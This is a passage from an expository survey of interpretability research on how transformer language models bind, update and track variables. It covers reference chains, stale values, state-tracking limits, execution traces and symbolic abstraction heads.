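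Variables in real code also have recognisable roles, such as counting up, accumulating a total or holding the best value so far. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes to recognise eleven such roles in five models, on code from four programming languages. When they replaced the variables' names with neutral ones, the chance that a probe would rank a variable with the role above one without it fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. So the models represent something about a variable's behaviour that doesn't depend on its name. It is less clear whether they use it. Pushing activations towards a role often changed the code the models wrote, but made it less likely to be correct. Vasson and colleagues found that these pushes were not clearly better overall than random ones at producing changes that left the program working.

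### How far language models follow a chain

None of these experiments on language models measured long chains. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested thirteen models on programs with three chains, each starting from a noun, as in `K = apple`, `B = K`, `D = B`. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Depending on the model, they could follow 1.4 to 3.6 lines with 80% accuracy in choosing among the three nouns. Qwen3-8B was right 83.5% of the time with three lines and 54% with four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion weights, reached 4.0 lines, so size helps only a little.

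Qwen3-8B also uses a different mechanism from the small transformer. It leaves the noun where it is until about layer 32 of 36. Earlier layers locate the noun in two steps. The first few lines each pick up information about which chain they belong to, and then the query follows another one or two references. A late layer then copies the noun. Prakash and colleagues found the same order, first the pointer and then the value, in stories about two characters. The small transformer instead carries the value itself from line to line, at least in short chains. Both procedures count as dereferencing, and behaviour alone would not distinguish them.

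Jin and colleagues then added a LoRA, a small trainable adjustment, at layer 14 of Qwen3-8B without changing the model's own weights. The adjustment has 65,537 numbers, less than 0.01% of the model. Training it on programs with two chains of up to 20 lines raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%. The adjustment works on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must be carrying information from line to line. When the researchers blocked attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line that defines its variable, accuracy on chains of six to twelve lines fell to about chance. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 had almost no effect.

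The adjusted models do fairly well with unfamiliar material. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers repeatedly, the adjustment reached 27 lines after four rounds on programs with two-letter names that its training had not included. Another adjustment, trained on code, raised accuracy on five-line chains of English sentences such as "B means the same as A" from 0% to 94%. But the results depend on details that wouldn't affect a program interpreter. In Qwen3-8B, mixing the lines of the two chains in a different order lowered accuracy on 24-line chains to 76.5%, and adding a third chain lowered accuracy on 16-line chains to 58%.

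Jin and colleagues have some evidence that the adjustment did not teach the model a new skill, even though it involved training on about 19,000 programs. The evidence comes from OLMo, a model whose developers published versions from different stages of training. Without adjustment, an early version and a later one both followed fewer than two lines. After the same kind of adjustment, the early version followed 10.2 lines and the later one 23.7. Ordinary training had evidently improved the mechanism for following references long before the model made much use of it.

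## How models handle a variable that changes

In almost all the experiments so far, a variable or name kept one value throughout. Ordinary programs change their variables all the time:

```
b = 8
q = b
b = 3
```

After the third line, b is 3 and q is still 8. A computer rebinds b by writing 3 at b's address, which erases the 8. A transformer can't erase the 8 this way, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the third line can't change the vectors computed for the first. The vector at the token 8 still includes the information that 8 is b's value, and the vector at the token 3 includes the same information about 3. A later attention head that retrieves b's value therefore has two matches and must favour the newer one.

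How much work an update takes depends on its kind. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four:

| Update | Example | What determines the current value |
|---|---|---|
| writing once | `x = 4` | the only line that sets x |
| overwriting | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | the latest line that sets x |
| incrementing | `x = x + 5` | the last overwrite and every increment since |
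| swapping | `x, y = y, x` | every swap, in the right order |

With overwriting, a model can ignore everything before the latest line that sets the variable. With increments, it needs all the recent lines but can add them up in any order. Swaps allow neither shortcut. If a, b and c hold 1, 2 and 3, swapping a with b and then b with c gives 2, 3, 1. The same two swaps in the opposite order give 3, 1, 2.

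The paper's benchmark, StateBench, builds all four versions from the same sequences, so they have the same number of variables and updates. Two language models with 7 billion weights did well on writing once and got about 90% right on overwriting, but they scored at chance on sequences with swaps at every length. Four commercial models from September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on writing once and overwriting, but their accuracy on increments and swaps fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

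### When the old value wins

Models can make mistakes even when a new value simply replaces the old one. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a stream of updates to as many as 46 variables and then had to give the last value of each. Finding that value is easy in principle because it always follows the variable's last mention, but the variable's earlier values make the task difficult for models.

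Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call it stale binding when a model answers with a variable's old value. They reassigned one variable repeatedly and used unrelated lines to keep the text the same length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without reassignments but got worse as old values accumulated, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o made such errors with 64 old values, although it answered every equally long prompt without reassignments correctly. With 256 old values, it gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right.

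The softmax in an attention head offers a simple explanation. Suppose a head copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight, and the current value's match score is higher than that of each of the *k* old values by *s*. Then

P(current value) = eˢ / (eˢ + k)

With an advantage of *s* = 3 and one old value, the head picks the current value 95% of the time. With 64 old values and the same advantage, it does so only 24% of the time, because the old values together outweigh the current one even though each is a worse match.

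Guo and colleagues found that the current value could still be read from two models, Qwen and Llama, when they answered wrongly. They trained linear probes on the final layer to choose among 21 candidate values. When a model answered with an old value, the probes gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. The models therefore fail mainly at selecting the current value. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for length.

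To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers raised the match scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors without making any correct answers wrong. A separate program identified the current value, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have identified it itself. The method also needed tuning to each input. With the same adjustment for every prompt, it corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

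### What a fixed number of layers can do

A model that executed a program step by step would keep a record of every variable's current value and update it after each line. Each update would depend on the previous one. Since information passes between token positions only once per layer, a 12-layer transformer could execute about 12 lines this way before it had to answer.

A more general limit applies to every method. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input, if their gates can compare counts with a threshold. Following an arbitrary finite-state machine, a device that moves between a limited number of states as it reads its input, is probably outside this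 class. So is keeping track of five shuffled variables, which is as hard as following any such machine. Both claims assume that TC⁰ differs from a larger class, NC¹, which is a standard conjecture.

The limit applies to inputs of unlimited length. When the length is bounded, a model can use fewer layers by combining neighbouring updates. This works because the result depends on the order of the swaps but not on which neighbours are combined first. Eight updates can be combined into four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. Doubling the number of updates adds only one round.

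In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that transformers can follow any finite-state machine if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, or four extra layers for each doubling of the length. Widening the layers instead would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the length. These results concern what transformers could do with suitable weights. The researchers also trained transformers on hard examples of such problems, and the depth the models needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length.

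Written-out reasoning also removes the limit. Each token a model writes becomes input to the next step and passes through all the layers. If the model writes down the new values after every update, it only has to read the latest values and apply one more update at each step. In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a number of written steps proportional to the input length lets a transformer follow any finite-state machine, whereas a logarithmic number adds little. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unbounded. The proofs use idealised forms of attention and don't establish whether training finds weights that implement these computations.

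Even with reasoning, models can still lose track of a variable that changes. Guo and colleagues gave two commercial models logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or other items around 16 slots, then asked for the current contents of a slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses were cut off at the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when given the final contents directly.

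The way a task is written can also change how hard it is. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking a chessboard is as hard as tracking five shuffled objects when the record gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. To know which piece moved, a reader has to know what stood on the starting square. A record that named every piece would provide much of this information.

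### Seven boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied the internal processing of ordinary language models as they followed changes described in English. Each text begins with the contents of seven boxes. Up to 12 operations follow, each of which puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves one to another box. The text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to list that box's contents.

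Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 2B. The task is hard for these models. With two solved examples in the prompt, the 70B model gave a box's exact contents 91% of the time after one operation on that box, and 57% after seven. CodeLlama never got above 29% when its prompt had no instructions or examples, even when the researchers left out empty boxes. It was much better at naming a correct first object after a single operation, and the researchers restricted many of their experiments to cases it got right.

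A model that executed the operations one by one should have a record of what is in all seven boxes by the end of the text. To look for this record, Tang and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 100 possible objects to predict which box held it, if any. At the last token, the probes were less than 30% accurate on objects that appeared in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Other probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

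The probes did no better at the period token just before the question, when the model might still need any of the boxes, than at the last token, when it needs only the one asked about. Wu and colleagues' small transformer had no readable table of its variables either. These results don't rule out a record spread over many tokens, since each probe used only one.

Tang and colleagues found no evidence that the model works through the changes to a box layer by layer after reading the question. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be most readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Both were most readable in about the same layers, though the earlier contents were less clear. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel at the last token.

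When objects are put into a box, the model gathers them through a mechanism much like the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found. Some attention heads find the phrases that mention the box and pass on their order numbers, and later heads use those numbers to fetch the objects. The same subspace carries the numbers for objects in the opening description and for objects added later, so the mechanism handles putting a watch into Box 1 like any other fact about Box 1.

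### A removal that ignores the box

Removing an object is different because the model has to suppress a word it would otherwise retrieve. Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes detected the removal at both "jar" and the box number. The researchers then deleted the directions that the probes used. Deleting them at "jar" often brought the jar back into the answer, but deleting them at the box number had no effect.

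The tag that matters is therefore on the jar, not on the pair of jar and box. In the original task no two boxes hold the same kind of object, so a model that suppresses the jar everywhere still answers correctly. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would not:

- **The object is in another box.** The coin is in Box 0 and the ring is in Box 3. The text then says to remove the ring from Box 0, where there is no ring. Box 3 should still contain the ring, but the tag suppresses it.
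- **Two boxes hold the same kind of object.** There is a coin in Box 0, and a ring and another coin in Box 3. After the removal of the coin from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain a ring and a coin. The tag leaves only the ring.
- **The object comes back.** The ring is in Box 0 and the coin is in Box 1. The text removes the coin from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain both, but the tag still suppresses the coin.

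They wrote 300 texts for each situation and counted how often the models wrongly left out the object. They then tried to repair the failures by deleting the tag at the object's token in a single layer. The table gives repair rates for the best layer, so they are somewhat inflated.

| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object is in another box | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
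| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| The object comes back | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The repairs are better evidence than the failure rates, because CodeLlama leaves out objects for many reasons. If deleting the tag restores an object, the tag was at least part of the cause. Deleting it restored the object in most failures of the first two situations. In the situation where an object comes back, the model also has to track the order of the two operations, and deleting a tag can't provide that information. The 0.50 for the larger model means little, because a failure rate of 0.01 leaves only about three texts to repair.

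The case where the object is in another box is also the least convincing example of a mistake. A person told to remove the ring from Box 0, when the only ring is in Box 3, might assume that the speaker got the number wrong. That explanation doesn't apply when there are two coins. In that case, an operation on one box changes the model's answer about another, which would never happen with a table of variables.

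The larger model almost always handled returning objects correctly and failed about half as often in the other two situations, so it must have something besides a tag that doesn't depend on the box or the order. Tang and colleagues saw signs of a removal mechanism specific to the box, but it was too weak to override the general one. They could not find a full circuit for removal.

### Combining updates in blocks

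Other transformers do learn a general algorithm for following changes. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow three or five objects through 100 reorderings and give the current order after each one. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model, which they fine-tuned on 900,000 sequences.

Li and colleagues predicted the internal patterns that several algorithms would produce. To tell the algorithms apart, they ran the model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first reordering, which changes every later state. They then patched activations from the original run into the run on the copy, for the first few positions at one layer, and checked whether this restored the original final answer. The number of positions they had to patch grew exponentially with depth, rather than by one position per layer, as it would if the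 model went through the sequence one step per layer.

That is what we would expect if each layer merged neighbouring blocks of updates, as in the grouping method above. After one round of merging, the vector at each position describes the combined effect of the last two reorderings, after two rounds the last four, and after three the last eight. Each vector describes how to get from one order to another, and it gives the current order only when its block reaches back to the start. Consistent with this, the number of positions where probes could read the current order also grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step execution in any of their models. They caution that these patterns are necessary for the algorithm but do not prove that a model uses exactly this one.

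Some models combined the algorithm with a shortcut. Every reordering amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps. Three objects have six possible orders, three reached by an even number of swaps and three by an odd number, so computing whether the total is even or odd rules out half of them. A model can do this in a few early layers by counting the odd reorderings, and some heads attended to exactly those. These models then used block merging to choose among the remaining orders. Models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

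Chance had a large influence on which method a model learned. Training runs that differed only in data order could produce different methods. Pythia usually learned plain merging if it was pretrained on ordinary text, and the shortcut if it started from scratch. But the pretrained version also learned the shortcut when it was first trained to predict only even or odd.

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, then failed abruptly. Seven rounds of merging cover 128 updates, so the number of layers could explain a cutoff near 100 if each round takes more than one layer. Training is the more likely cause, because the cutoff is close to the training length.

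### Why the two studies differ

Neither study found a model that executes updates one at a time. Li and colleagues' models combine all the updates, while Tang and colleagues' models retrieve and suppress individual objects. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference lies in the wording. Tang and colleagues' operations name the object, as in "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", so a model can find the apple's new box in that phrase without using the earlier operations. Li and colleagues' reorderings specify only which positions change places. Their effect on an object depends on where the earlier reorderings left it, so retrieval doesn't help.

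Training is another likely reason. Li and colleagues trained their models only on reorderings and corrected them after every step. The models in the boxes study had learned from ordinary text and code, where a rule such as "forget whatever the text removes" would usually give the right answer. A fair comparison would give the boxes task operations like "swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 3", which don't name the objects. StateBench comes close to this with its swaps, on which the open language models without special training performed at chance, while the commercial ones fell to chance only on long inputs.

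### Models that write out an execution

Programmers can record what a program does by writing down its variables after every line. The research group FAIR at Meta trained a language model on such records, called execution traces, and described it in *CWM* (2025). The model, Code World Model, has 32 billion weights, and its traces came from running more than 120 million Python functions as well as larger programs. For a short program, a trace looks roughly like this, with two dots for a variable that has not changed:

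```
x = 3        x: 3
y = x + 1    x: .., y: 4
x = y        x: 4, y: ..
```

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, had the model predict the output of short Python functions by writing out their traces. It was right on 85% of the functions in one benchmark and 91% in another. Strings made up 46% of the outputs in the first benchmark but 73% of the wrong answers. When Rahmani nested five simple operations on lists, numbers or other non-text data, the model made no mistakes in 70 tests. With five nested operations on strings, it was right only 25% of the time. The likely cause is how the model splits text into tokens. A separator such as "-." is one token on its own but may merge with neighboring characters into other tokens inside a longer string, so the model can't find it there.

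Rahmani also tested long sequences of reorderings, written as Python lines that reassign all five variables at once. The model's accuracy collapsed after 64 lines. The model usually updated the variables correctly but made mistakes when copying the next line of the program into the trace. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model got 90% of the final states right after 128 lines. If one wrong state makes every later state wrong, that is about one error in 1,200 updates.

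This accuracy depends on having the values written out. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the transformer Qwen3-0.6B on Python sessions of 64 commands that rearranged five variables, with print statements that revealed part of the current state. The model learned to follow simple swaps when a print statement followed every command, but it quickly lost track as the researchers spaced the print statements further apart, up to one for every four commands. It failed even sooner when the commands rearranged all the variables at once. A transformer that they trained from scratch on such commands didn't learn to track the variables either.

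The same requirement may explain why Li and colleagues' models succeeded, since their training data gave the complete state after every update. StateBench gives only the final state, and small transformers trained on it did not fully learn sequences with swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. These experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that the main difficulty is learning the algorithm from sparse feedback, and that a transformer's layers could carry out more than it normally learns.

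Siems and colleagues also trained a DeltaNet, a recurrent network that carries a matrix from token to token and updates it at each one. This network learned the task and continued to work on longer sequences than it had trained on. Each update multiplies the matrix by

I − β k kᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number between 0 and 2. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, this gives

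```
0  1
1  0
```

which swaps two entries exactly. In the trained network, only one head consistently set β near 2. Restricting that head to β of at most 1 ruined the network's accuracy, while restricting any other head made no difference. This is causal evidence that the network tracks the variables step by step inside, which nobody has for Code World Model.

Accurate traces are much weaker evidence about what happens inside a model, because the model can use its own output as memory, as with any chain of thought. They don't show that it could hold the variables in its activations over several lines.

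A more demanding test is to make the model skip lines. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool that lets programmers stop a program at a chosen line and inspect its variables. When asked to jump to a later line, the model has to give the values there without writing down those in between. The paper's model with 32 billion weights predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands, including jumps. It must either compute the skipped lines in its activations or guess their result from how the code looks, and accuracy alone can't show which. Researchers could test this by patching in a different value for a variable just before the jump and checking whether the predicted state changes as the skipped lines require.

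## How models apply rules to abstract variables

A program names its variables, so a model that reads `b = 8` only has to link the name to the number. Many rules have variables that don't appear in the text. For example, the infants in Marcus's experiment learned the pattern of "ga na ga", which we can write as ABA, where A and B are variables whose values change with each new sequence. Like the infants, a model that follows such a rule has to infer the variables from examples before it can bind values to them.

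### Copying what came next

Language models have a simpler way to continue a pattern. An induction head, like the one that continued "Aunt" with "Sally", predicts that whatever followed a token earlier in the text will follow it again. After `A B C A B`, it predicts C, because a head in an earlier layer has marked C as the token that came after B. The earlier head finds its target by position, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, while the induction head finds C by matching this mark to the current B. Barez and colleagues report that ablating induction heads in a small attention-only model damages its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Induction heads also appear abruptly in training, just as this ability improves sharply.

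An induction head is general in one respect, since the same weights work for any pair of tokens. But it depends on a literal repetition. Consider this prompt, in which `^` separates the items and each line follows the rule ABA:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The last token is `^`, and the correct next token is `ks`. So far, `^` has been followed only by `ilege`, `iac`, `yi`, `ptest` and `ixe`, so an induction head that repeats what followed an earlier `^` can't predict `ks`. The only thing `ks` shares with `iac` and `ptest` is its role in its line.

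### From tokens to variables and back

The prompt comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues' *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave Llama 3.1 70B two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made of random tokens, and the start of a third. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly. They propose that it does so in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head.

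Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second `iac`, such a head compares the token with the earlier ones in the line and matches it to the first. It then copies only the first token's position, whereas an ordinary head would copy the token `iac` itself. That position amounts to "this item is an A". The head produces the same result at the second `ptest`.

In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the last `^` of the prompt attend to the final items of the two complete lines and copy the variable from them. At this point, the model has predicted the variable "A" but not yet the token it stands for.

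Retrieval heads in later layers use this A as a query to find the item in the unfinished line that fills the role of A. They then copy that item, `ks`. This last stage is dereferencing, with A as the pointer and `ks` as the value. It requires the model to have already bound A to `ks`. Yang and colleagues assume that something like Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs does this binding, but they did not test that assumption.

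### Separating a token from its role

A head that seems to carry "A" may really carry `iac` or `ks`. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues wrote prompts in which the variable changes and the token doesn't, or the reverse. Leaving out the separators:

```
1 (ABA)   iac ilege iac   ptest yi ptest   ks ixe  → ks
2 (ABB)   ilege iac iac   yi ptest ptest   ixe ks  → ks
3 (ABA)   iac ilege iac   ptest yi ptest   ixe ks  → ixe
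```

Prompts 1 and 2 have the same answer, and their complete lines end in the same tokens, but those tokens are values of variable A in one prompt and variable B in the other. Prompts 1 and 3 have the same rule but different answers. The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time into prompt 1.

| Source of the patch | Position | Heads it should identify | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
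| prompt 2 | last item of each complete line | symbol abstraction heads | ixe |
| prompt 2 | end of the prompt | symbolic induction heads | ixe |
| prompt 3 | end of the prompt | retrieval heads | ixe |

The patches from prompt 2 are the clever part of the design. The answer `ixe` is wrong for both prompts, so a head that moves the model towards it can't be passing on a finished answer. Only "B instead of A" would have this effect. Each head received the score

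score = (logit of ixe − logit of ks, after the patch) − (the same difference before it)

and counted only if it passed a threshold that chance would give even one head in the model less than 5% of the time. Relatively few heads passed, and the three kinds appeared in the predicted order of layers. The score measures influence and not success. If `ks` led by 4 before the patch and by 3 afterwards, the score is 1 and the model still answers `ks`.

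The ablations show that the model depends on these heads. When the researchers removed the heads of one kind in order of their scores, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads of the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

They also tested whether the heads' outputs represent the variable or the token. An output that carries only the variable should be similar across prompts that share the variable, even if their tokens differ, while one that carries the token should be similar across prompts that share the token. The table gives the correlation of the measured similarities with each prediction.

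| Heads | Variable | Token |
|---|---|---|
| symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The variables are therefore not perfectly abstract, because they retain some information about the token, most clearly in the first stage. Part of the output does seem free of this information. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, for both kinds of head that carry variables. In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the model probably implements an approximate version of the three stages, but the final version leaves the question open.

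Symbolic induction heads overlap heavily (0.86) with the heads that produce function vectors, which are activations that represent a task the model has picked up from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Despite the name, they are distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the scores for the two types were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11).

### Other models and other tasks

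The paper's first version covered only one Llama model. The final version expands this to thirteen models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. With ten examples in the prompt, the four GPT-2 models did poorly, and the nine other models were nearly perfect. All nine had the three kinds of head in the expected order, while the GPT-2 models had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion weights, is not much larger than GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion. The amount or variety of training data could be the cause.

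Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in two kinds of analogy. In one, `[i j k]` becomes `[i j l]`, and the model has to apply the same change to other letters. In the other, the prompt gives pairs such as "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", and the model has to complete "energetic :" with "idle". The heads for letter analogies were moderately to strongly correlated with those for ABA and ABB, but for word analogies the correlations were low or negative, so no single set of heads handles variables in general. The word analogies also fit the idea of retrieval less well, because "idle" appears nowhere in the prompt. No pointer can lead to it, so the model must get the word from what it learned in training.

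Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied what the examples in the prompt contribute. Gemma 2 2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The same heads matter throughout, and their effect grows up to eightfold between one example and ten. Wessel then patched activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer:

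- With one example, patching all three kinds of head raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%.
- With no example at all, only the unfinished line, patching 16 of the model's 208 heads raised it from 1% to 56%.

In the second case, the prompt contains no rule. Given the same unfinished line, the model repeated the first item after a patch from an ABA prompt and the second item after a patch from an ABB prompt. The heads that apply a rule can evidently do so without any examples in the prompt, and examples determine which rule they apply.

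The patches are also a good test of abstraction, because the source prompt can use entirely different tokens. When Wessel patched only the symbolic induction heads in prompts with one example, Llama 3.1 8B reached 83% on ABA whether or not the two prompts shared tokens. Patches from prompts with different tokens had 69% of the effect of shared-token patches in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3 4B. So the signal is almost fully independent of the tokens in Llama but partly depends on them in Gemma and Qwen.

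### Variables or places in a line

In ABA and ABB, the variable A always comes first and B second, so "A" could just mean "whatever comes first". Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation.

Yang and colleagues tested what symbolic induction heads match on, using rules with four items (AABA, ABCB and ABCC). An ordinary induction head matches on the previous token, so its symbolic counterpart might match on the previous variable. The heads' queries and keys fitted this idea poorly (correlations of 0.33 and 0.29) and fitted position within the line much better (0.63 and 0.73). The heads seem to find the item in the same position in earlier lines and copy its variable, making little use of the sequence of variables before it.

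A place can serve perfectly well as a variable, since a memory address in a computer is also a place. But a rule that depends on places may break when the layout changes. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, found an extreme case in a small transformer that they trained to apply made-up functions. A prompt might contain

```
A = red    B = blue    D = pink    B S D = pink blue pink
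```

and ask for `A S B`. The function S puts its second argument first, then the first argument, then the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The transformer got 94% right on combinations of functions and colours that it had not seen in training. Its attention heads translate the example into places ("third, first, third"), attach the new arguments to those places, and read the colours off in that order. Probes found no trace of which function the model was applying, so it seems to handle every function through places alone.

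Tang, Lake and Jazayeri tested this by swapping the places of the two arguments inside the model. The main output head's attention moved to the other colour as predicted, but accuracy fell only to 76% because other heads do the same job in parallel. Then they wrote the function symbol first, as in `S A B`. Any person who understood the notation would adjust at once, but the model's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned a rule that works for any colours in only one layout.

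### What varied training data does

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed mathematically why a network would learn a general rule for ordinary induction when a simpler method also fits its training data. In their training sequences, a trigger token appears twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. Equally long stretches of random tokens precede the two triggers, so the answer is always exactly in the middle. With three random tokens in each stretch, the second trigger is token 9 and the answer is token 5. A model can learn an induction head or learn to copy the middle token. Both methods give perfect results in training, but only the induction head still works when the two stretches differ in length.

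The outcome depends on how varied the lengths are. If q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with stretches of length ℓ, the measure is

R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths

R is 1 when there is a single length and about 0.14 when there are ten equally common lengths from 10 to 19. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns an induction head if R is below one threshold and the shortcut if R is above another, and that both thresholds shrink as the number of possible triggers grows. The proof concerns a one-layer transformer whose input includes the identity of the previous token, so it doesn't need an earlier head to supply that information. The result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' small transformer, where line 1 was always the same distance from the query and the model kept a shortcut for it.

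Melody Li and Taylor Webb, who also worked on the Llama study, asked the same question in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on prompts with one example and an unfinished second line. To measure how far a model relies on an abstract role, they averaged its activations at the example's third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made of the same tokens. In new ABA prompts, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average in every layer, and they did the reverse in ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer the other pattern requires.

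| What varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| number of training prompts | near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000) |
| tokens tied to one role | near 0% (all) | 98% (none) |
| number of different tokens | 0% (50) | close to 100% (500) |
| number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (two) | 95% (ten) |

The first row is weak evidence about rules, because the models trained on the fewest prompts failed completely on new ones. The second row is the most informative. During training, Li and Webb used some tokens only as A and others only as B. If `mip` only ever appears as an A, then an example ending in `mip` must follow ABA, and the model needn't compare it with the other tokens. Even when every token had a fixed role, accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near 100%, so behaviour on those prompts gave no sign that the mechanism had changed.

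The result for ten rules may not be due only to the number of rules. The two rules have three items each and the ten have five, as in ABCBA, so the examples are also longer and some have a third variable. Either change could make a general mechanism more useful.

With few tokens, models reached high accuracy on new prompts with a flip rate near zero, even when no token had a fixed role. They may have learned a separate detector for each token, such as one that detects `mip` in both first and third place. This takes little capacity for fifty tokens but far more for ten thousand. Such a model would resemble the network Fodor and Pylyshyn described, which needs a new pair of nodes for each inference.

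Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a model first reached 95% accuracy, but with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that. With 50 tokens, it took about 6.5 times as long to rise as accuracy did. A much smaller model, with half a million weights instead of 86 million, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it was accurate, presumably because it was too small to learn the other solution. The timing of the measurements may also explain why models with 100 tokens and no fixed roles score 98% in one experiment and 5% in another.

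### Reversing the roles

The reversed-role test is a behavioral counterpart to the flip rate, which is measured inside the model. After the models were trained with fixed roles, Li and Webb gave them prompts in which the A tokens appeared as B and the B tokens as A, with the rules unchanged. This is the kind of test needed to address Marcus's argument, because the tokens are familiar and only their positions are new.

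Models trained on 100 tokens failed the test when every token had a fixed role in training, but did well when none did. Models trained on a larger vocabulary passed in both cases, even though training on fixed roles did not penalise them for relying on those roles. Comparing tokens was probably easier for them to learn than thousands of separate associations. Their success with fixed roles is better evidence of an operation over variables than any flip rate, because they applied the rule to values they had never seen in those roles.

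Li and Webb repeated the experiment with a binding task. The model reads two pairs and a name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and has to answer "tall". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens. They swapped the average activations for "first pair" and "second pair" at the final name. The flip rate was 100% when any token could be a name or an attribute, and 44% when each token could be only one or the other.

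This drop is harder to interpret. Knowing that "tall" is always an attribute doesn't reveal who is tall, and language models bind names and adjectives in ordinary language even though these mostly keep to their roles. The researchers measured flip rates with reversed roles in their experiments on fixed roles. If they also did so here, the model had to treat familiar attributes as names, which could explain the drop. A flip rate of 44% is also close to the 50% expected if the model picked one of the two attributes at random.

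### A network without attention

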